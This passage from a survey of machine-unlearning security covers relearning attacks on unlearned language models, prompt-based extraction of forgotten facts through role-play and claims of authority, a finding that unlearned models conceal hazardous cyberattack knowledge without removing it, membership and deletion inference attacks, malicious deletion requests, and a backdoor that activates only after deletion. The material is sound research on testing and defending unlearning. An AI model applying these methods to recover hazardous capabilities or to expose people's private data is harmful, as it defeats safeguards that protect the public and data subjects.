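Yoon and colleagues do check for the fact in their next experiment, which tests their own explanation: that what matters is shared syntax, meaning similar sentence structure. They used a Llama-2-7B model that had learned TOFU's 200 invented authors and made it forget ten of them. The target questions give an author's birthplace and date of birth and ask for the full name, and an answer counts only if it contains the exact name. They then fine-tuned the model on one of two sets:

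- other questions about the same forgotten authors, such as where they were born
- questions that ask for a full name in the same format, but about authors the model was allowed to keep

To measure how similar two sentences $s_1$ and $s_2$ are, they count the single-character edits $d(s_1,s_2)$ needed to turn one into the other:

$$\text{Sim}(s_1,s_2)=1-\frac{d(s_1,s_2)}{\max(|s_1|,|s_2|)}$$

Identical sentences score 1. The same-format set had an average similarity of 0.45 to the target questions, and the same-author set had 0.23. The score is a crude measure of syntax because it compares letters and ignores grammar, but it separates the two sets.

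Fine-tuning on the same-format questions restored more names than fine-tuning on the same-author questions with all three unlearning methods. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, for example, a few fine-tuning steps on the same-format questions restored names, while even many steps on the same-author questions recovered nothing. SCRUB, another method, suppressed the names earliest during unlearning, but the same-format questions fully restored them.

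This is strong evidence of residual knowledge, even without a retrained model for comparison, because the names are invented and don't appear in the same-format set. A model that had never trained on them would have almost no chance of producing one exactly. Recovery from the other set would have been much weaker evidence, because its questions come from the forget set and contain the authors' names, so an attacker who had them would already have the answers. It's striking that having the names in the questions didn't help.

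The finding means that an attacker who knows roughly how the developer phrased the forgotten text may not need any of it. The phrasing is easy to learn for TOFU, whose questions follow a few templates, but a collection of private letters may not have a common format to copy.

In some cases the attacker doesn't seem to need forgotten or related text. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, by Łucki and colleagues, reports that fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples could recover most of the hazardous capabilities of models unlearned with RMU. A developer who relies on RMU therefore can't assume that an attacker without forgotten text is harmless.

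### Where the facts came from and how researchers score forgetting

TOFU's facts may behave differently from facts a model picked up in pretraining. Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Anatomy of Unlearning*. Unlearning went more smoothly when the model had first been fine-tuned on the forget data, and the model retained 10–50% more of what it was supposed to keep. Unlearning applied directly to pretrained models was unstable and prone to relearning or severe damage. A method that passes a relearning test on TOFU could therefore still fail on WMDP or real personal data.

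This can't explain every disagreement, because JensUn did well on historical facts that its models had learned in pretraining, and Yoon and colleagues easily recovered TOFU names. The length of unlearning probably matters too. Singh and colleagues report JensUn's resistance after 400 steps, and in the TOFU experiment the names also became less accessible as unlearning went on. Comparing one method after 400 steps with another after 50 would partly measure the difference in training length.

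A developer can also choose a score that rewards something other than forgetting. *BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) combines three measurements on TOFU: the model's usefulness, how low a probability it gives the forgotten answers, and how little its own answers overlap with them. With BLADE, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model scores at least 0.80 for every size of forget set, while a model retrained without 1% of the authors scores only 0.655. The retrained model still gives those authors' answers an average probability of 0.166, and its own answers have a ROUGE-L overlap of 0.414 with them, presumably because it can guess the general form of an answer. A model beats it on this score by guessing worse, which doesn't show that the model retains less information about those authors.

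Toufikuzzaman and colleagues describe BLADE as robust under stress mainly because it stays stable when the forget set is four times larger or when four deletion requests arrive in sequence. That stability matters to a company that has to handle requests for years, but it isn't evidence that BLADE resists an attacker who fine-tunes the model. They also tested relearning, but with only one random seed.

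### An attacker who knows only what to ask

An attacker with query access can't fine-tune the model, but may know a question whose answer the model has forgotten. (Targeted Active Search, mentioned earlier, is for an attacker who doesn't know the question.) The simplest attack is to rephrase the question. Singh and colleagues wrote 15 paraphrases of each question and also tried putting a few retained questions and answers before it. They count a fact as forgotten only if every version fails to elicit it. Compared with asking once, this test raised measured accuracy on the forget set by 31% for the original model and by up to 43% for unlearned ones.

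He can also ask the same question repeatedly. Many evaluations take only the model's most likely answer, while a chatbot normally picks its words with some randomness. *Leak@k* measures how likely a forgotten fact is to appear in at least one of $k$ random answers, and reports that almost all existing methods fail this test. If each answer independently reveals the fact with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of them does is

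$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p=2\%$ and $k=100$, this is about 87%. But guessing also improves with repeated attempts. Someone who guesses at random among four options ten times will be right at least once about 94% of the time. The evaluator needs to take the same number of answers from a retrained model, and should consider whether the attacker could recognise the correct answer among 99 wrong ones.

In November 2026, Microsoft Research reported that changed questions and strategic prompts could recover information that models seemed to have forgotten in standard tests. The underlying study, *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026), used a second language model to write and refine prompts for four unlearned models. It tried eight approaches, including role-play and claims of authority, on 40 questions about two TOFU authors. The unlearned models scored above 0.91 on a standard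 measure of how closely their behaviour on the forget set matches a retrained model's, but between 72.8% and 84.3% of the attacks succeeded, close to the 87.5% for an unprotected model. Plain translations of the questions into seven other languages leaked only 2.95%.

These success rates are probably inflated. An attack counts as successful if another model gives the answer a leakage score above 0.2, so a partial match can be enough. The researchers checked ten answers by hand and agreed with the automatic verdict on seven. Some prompts also ask the model to continue a passage that already contains part of the target information. The unprotected model's 87.5% is a ceiling for the attack, but without a floor from a retrained model given the same prompts, we can't tell how much of the 72.8% comes from residual knowledge.

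An attacker who can see a model's probabilities may learn more than one who sees only its text. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), published by Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap found that most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide hazardous knowledge without removing it. They tested 23 publicly available unlearned models on WMDP's 1,987 cybersecurity questions, according to Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento sobre ciberataques* (2026). The models' accuracy on the standard test had fallen towards chance. But when Shone and Dunlap compared the probabilities each model gave to the text of the possible answers, 14 of the 23 still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions the original model had answered correctly.

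They also looked inside the models. Some methods seem to add noise that disrupts the calculation of the answer, and others let the model calculate it and then suppress it near the end. Restoring a small group of altered neurons brought lost answers back in some models, while restoring randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect, so the recovery depended on those particular neurons. Inc. Russia puts the size of that group at a few dozen out of about 460,000 neurons.

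The study didn't test whether the 14 models could help anyone carry out an attack. It is also unclear how they would compare with a retrained model. WMDP methods train a model to forget a particular collection of text, but the model may have learned the same facts from other text, so a model retrained without that collection might also rank many correct answers first. The finding counts against a developer's claim to have removed a dangerous capability, but it doesn't refute a narrower claim to have removed the influence of specific documents.

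In tests on TOFU, *UnlearningSoup* (2026) found relearning through fine-tuning substantially more aggressive than prompt-based attacks. A model's resistance to prompt-based attacks is therefore weak evidence that it would resist attackers who can fine-tune it after its weights are released.

### How far the defences hold as the attacker gets more data

Yoon and colleagues propose a defence based on their explanation. Before unlearning, the developer paraphrases the forget set into many different sentence structures, so that the model doesn't learn to suppress only one format. They report that this consistently reduces benign relearning, speeds up forgetting and does less damage to the model's general usefulness. The defence takes little extra work and targets an attacker (or a careless customer) whose text only resembles the forgotten questions. These results don't show how well it would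 work against someone who holds part of the forget set.

JensUn has evidence against a wider range of attackers. It trains the model to answer forgotten questions with a fixed phrase, such as "No idea", and to keep its original answers to everything else. To measure the distance between the model's output $Q$ and the target $P$, it uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\text{JSD}(P\,\|\,Q)=\tfrac12 D_{KL}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12 D_{KL}(Q\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$$

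This measure has an upper limit, so the model can't keep reducing its training error by moving further from its original behaviour, as it can with gradient ascent. The gradient is also small at the start of training. Let $q$ be the model's probability for the next word of "No idea". The gradient with respect to the model's output scores has size $2(1-q)$ with the ordinary Kullback–Leibler divergence and $q(1-q)\log\frac{1+q}{q}$ with JensUn's measure. At $q=0.001$, these are about 2 and 0.007. Singh and colleagues argue that this prevents the early damage that other methods can't repair, and lets them continue unlearning for much longer.

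A model could meet this objective by learning to say "No idea" while still keeping the answer. The case for JensUn therefore depends on the relearning tests, in which models unlearned with it resisted fine-tuning on other topics, on the retain set and on part of the forget set. These models also revealed little or nothing when Singh and colleagues stored their weights at lower precision, which brings back knowledge in some other unlearned models and which an attacker can do without any text.

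MCU is for an attacker with a large share of the forgotten data. Xiao and colleagues found that ordinary unlearning mostly changes a model's activity along a few dominant directions, which many examples share. Fine-tuning on some of the examples then reverses the change for the rest. With some simplifying assumptions, they estimate that after $T_r$ steps of relearning the attacker has undone a fraction

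$$1-\exp(-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T_r)$$

of the change along direction $k$, where $\sigma_k^2$ is how much the activity varies in that direction and $c$ is a constant. If ten steps undo 95% of the change in a dominant direction, they undo only about 3% in a direction with a hundredth of the variance. By the same formula, though, 1,000 steps would undo 95% there as well, so a patient attacker would eventually succeed. Xiao and colleagues have a further argument that he wouldn't, because the training signals in the minor directions cancel out across examples. The experiment with 80% of the forget set supports them up to a point, but as the table showed, MCU needs CIR to have much effect.

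BLADE has a weakness that a relearning test wouldn't reveal. It stores all its changes in LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights attached to the frozen original model. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues consider it a benefit that the developer can restore the original model by switching the adapters off. If the developer released the adapters as a separate file, an attacker could do the same without any data or training. The developer therefore needs to merge the adapters into the main weights before release.

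None of these methods can stop an attacker who has the whole forget set from teaching it to the model again. Preventing this would require making the model resist fine-tuning, and according to the post on Deeb and Roger's work, all existing techniques of this kind can be broken. But a developer can avoid leaving knowledge in the model that makes relearning faster. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that current unlearning fails after a few steps of adversarial fine-tuning, and describes filtering the unwanted material out of the training data instead. Shone and Dunlap also suggest isolating dangerous knowledge during training, according to Infobae. A model that never trained on the material has nothing to relearn, although this doesn't help someone whose data is already in a finished model.

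## Attackers who request the deletion or run unlearning themselves

Someone whose data was used to train a model can ask the provider to remove it, as Ana did in the face-recognition example. A requester who wants to attack the model already knows which records it has to forget and can query it before and after the deletion.

Two other attackers can get similar knowledge without asking the provider for anything. An outsider who knows the unlearning method can study the traces it leaves in shadow models. Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can unlearn a copy and keep both versions. A defence that stops one of these three attackers may not stop the others.

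### What each attacker needs and what it costs

The requester must have contributed data, kept a copy, and be able to query the model. These requirements are very easy to meet. Her likely targets are other people whose data the provider deleted in the same update, or people in the retain set, who never asked for a deletion and may not know that one took place.

The outsider needs data that resembles the training set, and enough compute to train shadow models. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* describes the procedure as part of an attack called TC-UMIA, which sorts records into forgotten, retained and unseen (never used for training). The attacker trains a shadow model on part of his data, then unlearns a random selection of those records from it. He now has records from all three groups and knows which group each belongs to. He runs equal numbers from each group through the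 shadow model from before and after unlearning, and records the probability each version assigns to the correct label. He trains a small classifier to predict a record's group from these two probabilities, or from their sum and difference.

For example, suppose the probability falls from 0.99 to 0.60 for a forgotten record, stays at 0.99 for a retained one and stays at 0.55 for an unseen one. The difference is 0.39 for the forgotten record and zero for the other two. The sum distinguishes those two, because it is 1.98 for the retained record and 1.10 for the unseen one.

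The outsider doesn't need to know the provider's unlearning method very well, so a provider shouldn't rely on keeping it secret for protection. TC-UMIA's score is the share of records it sorts correctly, and guessing would give 33%. The score fell by at most 4.04 percentage points when the shadow model had a different architecture from the target, 7.65 points when it used a different unlearning algorithm, and 1.54 points when it was trained on a different dataset. The datasets were all collections of everyday images, so the dataset result is weak evidence about an attacker who has everyday photographs and targets a model trained on X-rays.

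Compute is a bigger obstacle for large models. In the TC-UMIA experiments, the attack on a language model sorted up to 73.68% of records correctly, but that model was a text classifier with only 70 million parameters. Training even one shadow copy of a leading chatbot would be far too expensive for most attackers.

An attacker with open weights needs only the downloaded model and some records to unlearn. Gradient ascent takes a few training steps and doesn't require the retain set. The attacker can then query the original and unlearned models as often as they like, and the provider can't see the queries or revoke access to either model.

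However, his second version tells him less than you might expect. Let $\theta_o$ be the original weights, $\theta_u$ the weights he gets by unlearning his records $D_f$, and $M$ the fact of whether somebody else's record was in the training set. Write $I(M;X \mid D_f)$ for the mutual information, which measures how much $X$ reduces his uncertainty about $M$ when he already has $D_f$. If his unlearning method uses only $\theta_o$, $D_f$ and random numbers, then

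$$I(M;\theta_o,\theta_u \mid D_f) = I(M;\theta_o \mid D_f)$$

because he computed the second model from things he already had. Unlearning a copy may make an existing trace easier to find, but it can't add a new one. A provider that retrains or fine-tunes on the retain set is in a different position, since its new model has trained on those people's records again and can reveal something the old one didn't.

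The copy is more useful for practice. The attacker can use it to study how unlearning changes this particular model, without training a shadow model from scratch, and to test a deletion request before sending it to the provider.

### The Dual-View Inference Attack

*Dual-View Inference Attack* (Lulu Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies a requester who wants to know whether other people's records are in the retain set. She asks the provider to remove her own data and queries the model before and after the removal. She sees the probability of each label but not the weights. She also knows the architecture, the training and unlearning procedures, and the distribution of the training data, so she can train shadow models. This threat model combines the requester with the outsider.

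The case for using two views can be put in terms of mutual information. Let $s_o$ and $s_u$ be the outputs of the original and unlearned models on a candidate record, and $M$ whether that record is in the retain set. The extra information from seeing both, compared with seeing only the original's output, is

$$I(M;s_o,s_u)-I(M;s_o)=I(M;s_u\mid s_o)$$

This can't be negative. It is positive if the unlearned model treats retained and unseen records differently when the original model gave them the same output.

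Lulu Xue and colleagues state a simpler condition, that the second view helps if and only if unlearning changes the outputs by different amounts for retained and unseen records. But a difference isn't always enough. If unlearning ruins the model so badly that it gives every record the same output, the change depends only on the original output. The change can then differ between the two groups even though the second view adds nothing. Their proof avoids this case only by assuming that the change contains information the single view lacks.

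The intuition behind the attack is still plausible. A model that has memorised a retained record stays confident about it after someone else's data is deleted. Its prediction for an unseen record depends on what it learned from other records, so deleting some of them is more likely to change that prediction.

1. The attacker asks both models about each candidate $x$ with correct label $y$, and subtracts the first probability from the second: $\Delta = \theta_u(x)_y - \theta_o(x)_y$.
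2. She converts the result to $\phi(\Delta)=\log\frac{1+\Delta}{1-\Delta}$. The difference always lies between −1 and 1, and this stretches it over the whole number line so that a normal distribution can fit it.
3. She trains shadow models, unlearns some data from them, and calculates the same quantity for records she knows to be retained or unseen. She fits one normal distribution to each group.
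4. For each candidate, she divides the density of the retained distribution at $\phi(\Delta)$ by that of the unseen distribution. If the ratio is above 1, she concludes that the record is in the retain set.

If the probability for one picture falls from 0.99 to 0.98, $\phi(\Delta)$ is about −0.02. If the probability for another falls from 0.80 to 0.50, it is about −0.62. When the values for retained records cluster tightly around zero, the first picture is probably retained and the second probably isn't.

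In the main experiment, the provider removed 5% of the training data and retrained. The attacker trained four original shadow models and made 16 unlearned versions of each, or 68 training runs if she also unlearned by retraining. She then judged 1,000 pictures, half retained and half unseen, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table shows the accuracy when the same procedure uses one model's confidence or the difference between the two models' confidence. SVHN is a dataset of house numbers, and ALLCNN is a small image classifier.

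| Dataset and model | Original only | Unlearned only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ALLCNN | 82.21% | 83.30% | 91.41% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 84.20% | 85.75% | 93.86% |
| SVHN, ALLCNN | 68.74% | 69.60% | 82.22% |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 69.95% | 70.18% | 82.10% |

The unlearned model alone is hardly more revealing than the original. Comparing the two models adds 8 to 13 points, so most of the extra risk comes from the attacker having both.

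In *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*, an older membership attack on the unlearned model alone is at most 1.6 points more accurate than the same attack before unlearning. The accuracies in the paper's table count both retained pictures the attack missed and unseen pictures it wrongly flagged. The paper also reports a more alarming result, that the attack recognised about 80% of retained CIFAR-10 pictures before unlearning and more than 90% afterwards. This figure leaves out the wrongly flagged pictures, so an attack that flagged everything would score 100%.

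Whether the deletion causes the leak is less clear. Retraining starts from new random weights, and any two training runs will disagree more about pictures they haven't seen than about pictures they have memorised. A control would be to retrain on the full dataset and run the attack on the original and retrained models. If it works just as well, every routine model update exposes people in the same way. Lulu Xue and colleagues found the attack weaker against approximate unlearning, which starts from the original weights. This fits the random-restart explanation, although they attribute it to approximate methods disturbing the retained data more.

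The best result may also be partly due to an unusually poor retrained model. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, retraining without 5% of the data reduced accuracy on unseen pictures from 81.28% to 67.12%, a surprisingly large loss for such a small deletion. Unseen pictures are easy to spot when a model has become much worse at classifying them. But the attack still reached 82% on SVHN, where the models lost less than one point, so the drop in accuracy can't explain the whole effect.

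A single customer is unlikely to own 5% of a training set, which here was more than a thousand pictures. A hospital that withdraws its patients' records could reach that share, and an individual attacker can exploit other people's deletions in the same update. The attacker doesn't need to know the exact share. When the shadow models forgot 10% and the real model forgot 5%, the attack's accuracy fell by less than three points. The attack also remained strong with 2.5% removed, but these results don't show whether it would work after one person's 20 photographs were deleted from a large model.

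### Why retraining can expose the people who stay

The attack worked best in that experiment, where the provider did what the standard definition of unlearning requires. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* that retraining is the wrong standard for privacy. They consider an attacker who supplies some of the data and then requests its deletion.

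Their simplest example is a median. Suppose five employees earn 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 thousand, and their company publishes the median, 50. Alice, who earns 70, asks the company to delete her record. Four salaries remain, so the company publishes the lower of the middle two, which is 40. Alice has learned a colleague's salary, even though the company recalculated the median correctly and the colleague never requested a deletion.

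Because an exact median can reveal somebody's salary even without deletions, Cohen and colleagues construct a task that a provider can perform once with differential privacy, but not repeatedly after deletions. The dataset holds personal records and some blank records that the attacker contributed. The number of blank records determines which block of $t$ counting questions about the personal records the provider has to answer. The provider can answer one block with enough noise to protect everyone. But each time the attacker deletes enough blanks, the provider has to retrain and answer the next block. After about $n/t$ rounds, the attacker has approximate answers to all $n$ questions. Dwork and Yekhanin had shown that such answers are enough to reconstruct almost the whole dataset, unless the errors are at least of order $\sqrt{n}$.

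She needs $3kn/t$ blank records, where $k$ is how far the provider may miscount them. This number has to grow with the dataset, but it can grow as slowly as we like, so a tiny group of contributors could expose nearly everyone else. (The theorem uses an unusually weak privacy guarantee for the single release. With a stronger one, the attacker needs more records.)

The theorem refutes the general claim that a model is private if it matches a retrained one. Its task was designed so that deleting a blank record triggers new questions, which doesn't happen in an image classifier, so the result isn't an estimate of the risk for any real model. The Dual-View experiment is better evidence about real models, and the leak there revealed much less than a reconstruction would.

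Cohen and colleagues propose a new requirement, which they call being undeleted-safe. Let $A(D)$ be the first release and $A(D,y_1,\dots,y_i)$ the release after the provider deletes records $y_1$ to $y_i$. There must be a procedure $\text{Sim}$, which doesn't have the remaining data, such that

$$\text{Sim}\big(A(D),y_1,\dots,y_k\big)\approx\big(A(D),\,A(D,y_1),\,\dots,\,A(D,y_1,\dots,y_k)\big)$$

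Anyone with the first release and the deleted records could have produced all the later releases from those alone, so the later releases reveal nothing more about the people whose records remain. Stricter versions of this guarantee cover an attacker who chooses each deletion after seeing the previous result.

A noisy total meets this requirement. Suppose a company publishes its total salary bill with random noise added. When Alice leaves, the company subtracts her salary from the published figure and publishes the result. Anyone who knows her salary could have done the subtraction, so her colleagues lose no privacy. The noise also doesn't have to grow with the number of deletions, as it would if the company had to protect the deleted people too.

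But Alice loses her privacy, because anyone who compares the two totals learns exactly what she earned. Cohen and colleagues accept this because Alice can weigh the risk before she asks, while her coworkers get no choice. That is reasonable if someone tells her about the risk, but it is an odd outcome for a right meant to protect the person who uses it. The definition also doesn't require forgetting. A provider that ignores every deletion request satisfies it, so it can only supplement an unlearning standard.

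In a follow-up from an overlapping team, *Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms*, Kaplan, Kohen and colleagues (2026) set two requirements. Any two histories that leave the same data behind must lead to the same distribution of answers from then on, and the entire sequence of releases must be differentially private, which protects both deleted and remaining people. They meet both requirements for sums, histograms and some kinds of clustering, with no substantial increase in error over privacy alone. For counting distinct items, they prove that meeting both forces large errors even on easy data. None of their constructions is for a neural network.

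The undeleted-safe definition reverses the usual ranking of unlearning methods for neural networks. If a developer publishes the weights and then unlearns by gradient ascent on the forget set alone, anyone with the weights and the forgotten records could repeat the calculation, so the people whose data remains lose no further privacy. Nobody outside could repeat retraining, because it uses the retain set. But the model and the forget set aren't always enough to determine what retraining would have produced, so a method that uses only those two makes it harder to guarantee anything to the person whose data is deleted.

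### Choosing what the provider unlearns

A requester who can choose or alter the records submitted for deletion can damage the model. *A Duty to Forget, a Right to be Assured?* (Hongsheng Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) studies a cloud service that holds no training data, so users have to upload the records they want it to forget. An attacker with only query access makes barely visible changes to the uploaded pictures that move them close to the border between two classes, which causes the service to unlearn more than it should.

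On CIFAR-10, a classifier had 79.3% accuracy after a request to unlearn 400 unaltered aeroplane pictures, but 73.5% when the request used altered ones. Most of the damage was to aeroplanes, where accuracy fell to about 30%, compared with 82% after the unaltered request. With 2,000 pictures, overall accuracy was 66.4% after the altered request and 78.7% after the unaltered one. On CIFAR-100, the attack reduced overall accuracy by less than one point, partly because the attacked class makes up only 1% of that dataset.

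Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) found in *Unlearn and Burn* that an attacker can do far more damage if they have the weights and can calculate how each change to a picture will affect the model after unlearning. In their experiments, the provider used gradient ascent to unlearn, and between 10 and 100 altered pictures reduced a CIFAR-10 model's accuracy on retained data by more than 90 percentage points on average. On the larger ImageNet dataset, the average drop was 97 points with 100 pictures and 32 with 10, though the results with 10 varied greatly between attempts. These figures come from the best of several attack settings for each set of pictures, so an attacker with only one try might do worse.

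Open weights make this attack much easier because the attacker can prepare the request on his own copy of the model. When Huang and colleagues prepared requests on a shadow model instead, requests with 10 pictures still lowered the target's accuracy by 48 points on average, but requests with 100 pictures lowered it by less than 4.

These results show why a threat model should list control of the forget set separately from knowledge of it. Someone who steals a provider's deletion log and backups knows exactly what is in the forget set but can't change what the model unlearns. Huang and colleagues reduced accuracy on retained data by 67 points with ten images that started as random pixels. Their attacker had none of the training data and succeeded because the provider unlearned whatever the attacker sent. *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (Arazzi, Nocera and Vinod P., 2025) shows that an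 attacker who controls both training data and deletion requests can also create a backdoor, by planting a weak hidden trigger in the training data that takes full effect only after the provider deletes other, harmless records.

### Checking that the requested records were in the training data

A provider could reject requests to delete records it never used, but honest users may send slightly different files, such as a photograph saved again with more compression. Huang and colleagues tested whether image fingerprints and similar measures could separate malicious pictures from harmless re-saved ones. These measures worked fairly well when the attacker could change the pictures freely. When the attacker kept the changes small, most did worse than guessing, because the malicious pictures were closer to the originals than the re-saved ones were.

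A provider is safer if it uses the uploaded picture only to look up the stored original and then unlearns the original, because altered pictures then never reach the unlearning algorithm. But the attacker can still choose which valid records to submit. When Huang and colleagues tried 3,000 random selections of ten real training pictures, the worst left the model with a 30.9% error rate on retained data, compared with 3.8% for a typical selection. The lookup also requires the provider to keep the training data, which the service in Hongsheng Hu and colleagues' scenario doesn't have.

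This check affects only the requester, because the outsider and the person with open weights don't submit anything. It affects her only if she submits false or altered records. Her request in the Dual-View attack is genuine, so it would pass.

### Batching requests

If a provider batches many deletions into one update, the requester cannot assume that her records caused a change. In the salary example, two published totals would reveal only the combined salary of everyone who left. This protection fails if she can fill most of the batch with her own requests, because she can then subtract the salaries she knows. Batching also gives her fewer releases to compare, which blocks the reconstruction in the Tel Aviv study if she has too few rounds to collect the answers she needs.

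Batching deletion requests doesn't stop the Dual-View attack, which doesn't depend on knowing whose deletion caused a change. The attack did about as well with 10% of the data removed as with 5%, when its shadow models had the same share removed. TC-UMIA became more accurate as the forget set grew from 0.1% to 40% of the training data. So a provider that saves up requests for one large update may protect individual requesters while making it easier to classify everyone's records. Until the update runs, the provider also has to keep data that people have asked it to delete.

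Batching therefore stops a requester who needs to isolate individual deletions or see many updates. It doesn't prevent an outsider from training shadow models, and it has no effect on someone who runs unlearning on their own copy of the model.

### Withdrawing the old model at once

Comparing the final model with the original added 8 to 13 points to the Dual-View attack, so an obvious defence is to take the original offline as soon as its replacement is ready. This works against an outsider who learns of the update too late and a requester who thinks of a new candidate after the switch, since both must rely on the final model alone.

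A requester who plans ahead can get around it by saving the original model's answers about her candidates. To stop her, the provider would always have to limit what the model reveals. Showing only the top label reduced TC-UMIA's score on a small CIFAR-10 model from 62.87% to 53.33%, still well above guessing. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training to reduce memorisation, reduced the score to 43.93% and lowered test accuracy by about five points. Training with differential privacy reduced the attack to roughly guessing, but test accuracy fell from 68% to 50% or less. Lulu Xue and colleagues also stopped their attack with differential privacy, but accuracy fell by 33 to 43 points.

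Withdrawal also conflicts with verification, because an honest user may want to compare the two models to confirm that the provider deleted the data as promised. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) acknowledges that a clear sign of deletion can also reveal who was in the data. It proposes giving an internal auditor access to the comparison, while a separate component suppresses the telltale behaviour in the outputs that everyone else sees. This depends on the provider controlling how people run the model, because someone who has the weights can leave out a component that acts only on the outputs.

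Withdrawal also doesn't remove copies of open weights that people have already downloaded. Of the defences here, only dropout and differential privacy offer any protection against someone who compares such a copy with a later unlearned version, because they limit what the model memorises. The developer has to apply them before the first release.

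## Testing candidate records by membership inference

An attacker may have a list of candidate records and want to know which a provider has deleted. For example, a former hospital employee may have kept old patient records and want to find the people who have since asked the hospital to remove their data from its model. She has exact copies of some forgotten records but can't tell which they are, so her data access is grey-box. Her chances of success depend partly on whether she can query the original model as well as the unlearned one.

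### Comparing the original and unlearned models

*When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) was the first paper to measure how much an attacker can learn from the original and unlearned models together. The attacker queries both models with a candidate record and gets a list of class probabilities from each. She joins the two lists or subtracts one from the other, then gives the result to a small classifier that predicts whether the provider deleted the record. She trains this classifier on the outputs of shadow models, for which she chose the deleted records herself.

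In the main experiments, Chen and colleagues deleted one record at a time and retrained from scratch, so the unlearning was exact. They measured success by the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the attack scores a random forgotten record higher than a random record the model never trained on. Guessing gives 0.5. The table compares their attack with ordinary membership inference on the original model. Overfitting is the model's accuracy on its training data minus its accuracy on new data.

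| Dataset and model | Overfitting | AUC, original model only | AUC, both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, decision tree | 1.9 points | 0.497 | 0.882 |
| Insta-NY, logistic regression | 6.9 points | 0.490 | 0.983 |
| MNIST, small neural network | 0.3 points | 0.496 | 0.511 |
| Adult, small neural network | 0.4 points | 0.503 | 0.506 |
| Insta-NY, small neural network | 25.5 points | 0.553 | 0.619 |
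| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 38.3 points | 0.548 | 0.719 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 46.5 points | 0.630 | 0.881 |

Deleting a person's record from a decision tree can leave her with less privacy than she had before. If the tree responds to its training records much as it does to new ones, its predictions alone don't reveal who was in the training set. But removing a record can change how the tree divides up similar records. The prediction for the deleted record then changes while most others stay the same, and an attacker who compares predictions from before and after the deletion can see which one changed.

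Chen and colleagues conclude that their attack is relatively independent of overfitting. The results for the decision tree and the logistic regression fit this conclusion, but those for the neural networks in the same table do not. The attack's AUC on the neural networks is close to 0.5 when overfitting is below one point and rises to 0.881 as overfitting increases. A likely reason is that two training runs of a neural network differ anyway, which hides the effect of a single record unless the model has memorised it.

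Deleting several records together also made the attack less accurate. With logistic regression on Insta-NY, the AUC fell from 0.972 for a single deletion to 0.842 when ten of 5,000 records were deleted in one update. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that TC-UMIA becomes more accurate as the forget set grows. The difference may come from the models. A single deletion changes a simple model noticeably, and other deletions in the same update obscure that change. A large neural network hardly changes when one record is deleted, so a bigger update gives the attacker more evidence.

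### Why hiding the probabilities may not help

Chen and colleagues tested whether a provider could stop the attack by returning less information. Returning only the highest probability made little difference. Returning only the predicted label reduced the AUC to roughly 0.5, because deleting one record rarely changes the label.

Later attacks got around this defence. *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared several attacks under the same conditions. When a retrained ResNet-18 returned only labels, the 2021 attack was correct for 50.2% of CIFAR-10 pictures, no better than guessing. A 2022 attack by Lu and colleagues, which alters each picture and tracks how the labels change, was correct for 93.7%. On chest X-rays, the figures were 50.2% and 81.3%.

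The 2022 attack did better with labels alone than the 2021 attack did with full probabilities (60.7% on CIFAR-10). Extra information can't make an attacker weaker, so the 2021 classifier must use the probabilities poorly. A provider that tested its label-only service against that classifier would wrongly conclude that the service was safe.

Qian and colleagues also ran both the 2021 method and the textual unlearning leakage attack, which targets language models, on GPT-Neo, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters. They report that attacks designed for image classifiers work well on language models after some adaptation. The defences they tested against attacks that compare the original and unlearned models had only limited success.

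### The likelihood-ratio test

If the provider has replaced the original model and the attacker saved none of its answers, she can query only the final model. Simply flagging every candidate for which that model is unusually confident can give wrong answers, because confidence also depends on how easy a record is to classify. An ordinary photograph of a cat might get a confidence of 95% whether or not the model ever trained on it. A cat mislabelled as a chair might get 2% for "chair" from a model that never trained on it, and 30% from one that trained on it and then imperfectly forgot it. A 90% threshold would flag the ordinary cat and miss the mislabelled one.

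The likelihood-ratio test avoids this by asking what is normal for each record. Naderloui and colleagues use it in their attack, RULI. For a candidate $z$ and an unlearned model $\theta_u$, the attacker calculates

$$\Lambda(z)=\frac{p(\theta_u \mid Q_u(z))}{p(\theta_u \mid Q_h(z))}$$

Here $Q_u(z)$ is the distribution of models that trained on $z$ and then unlearned it, and $Q_h(z)$ is the distribution of models that never trained on $z$ but unlearned other data. A ratio above 1 means the model looks more like one that unlearned $z$ than one that never trained on it.

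Nobody can write down a distribution over whole neural networks, so the attacker reduces each model to one number, its confidence in the correct label for $z$. In the image experiments, Naderloui and colleagues trained 90 shadow models, with each candidate retained in about 30, unlearned from about 30 and left out of about 30. The attacker fits one smooth curve to the numbers from the unlearned group and another to those from the left-out group. She then queries the real model about $z$ and compares the heights of the two curves at the confidence it returns. If the unlearned curve has a height of 2.4 there and the left-out curve 0.08, for instance, the ratio is 30, and she has good reason to think that the provider deleted the record.

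If the curves were exact, no other test of this number could identify more forgotten records at the same false-positive rate, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma. But 30 examples give only a rough estimate of the ends of each curve, and an attacker who wants very few false positives depends on those ends. An attacker who trains more shadow models may therefore do better than the published results.

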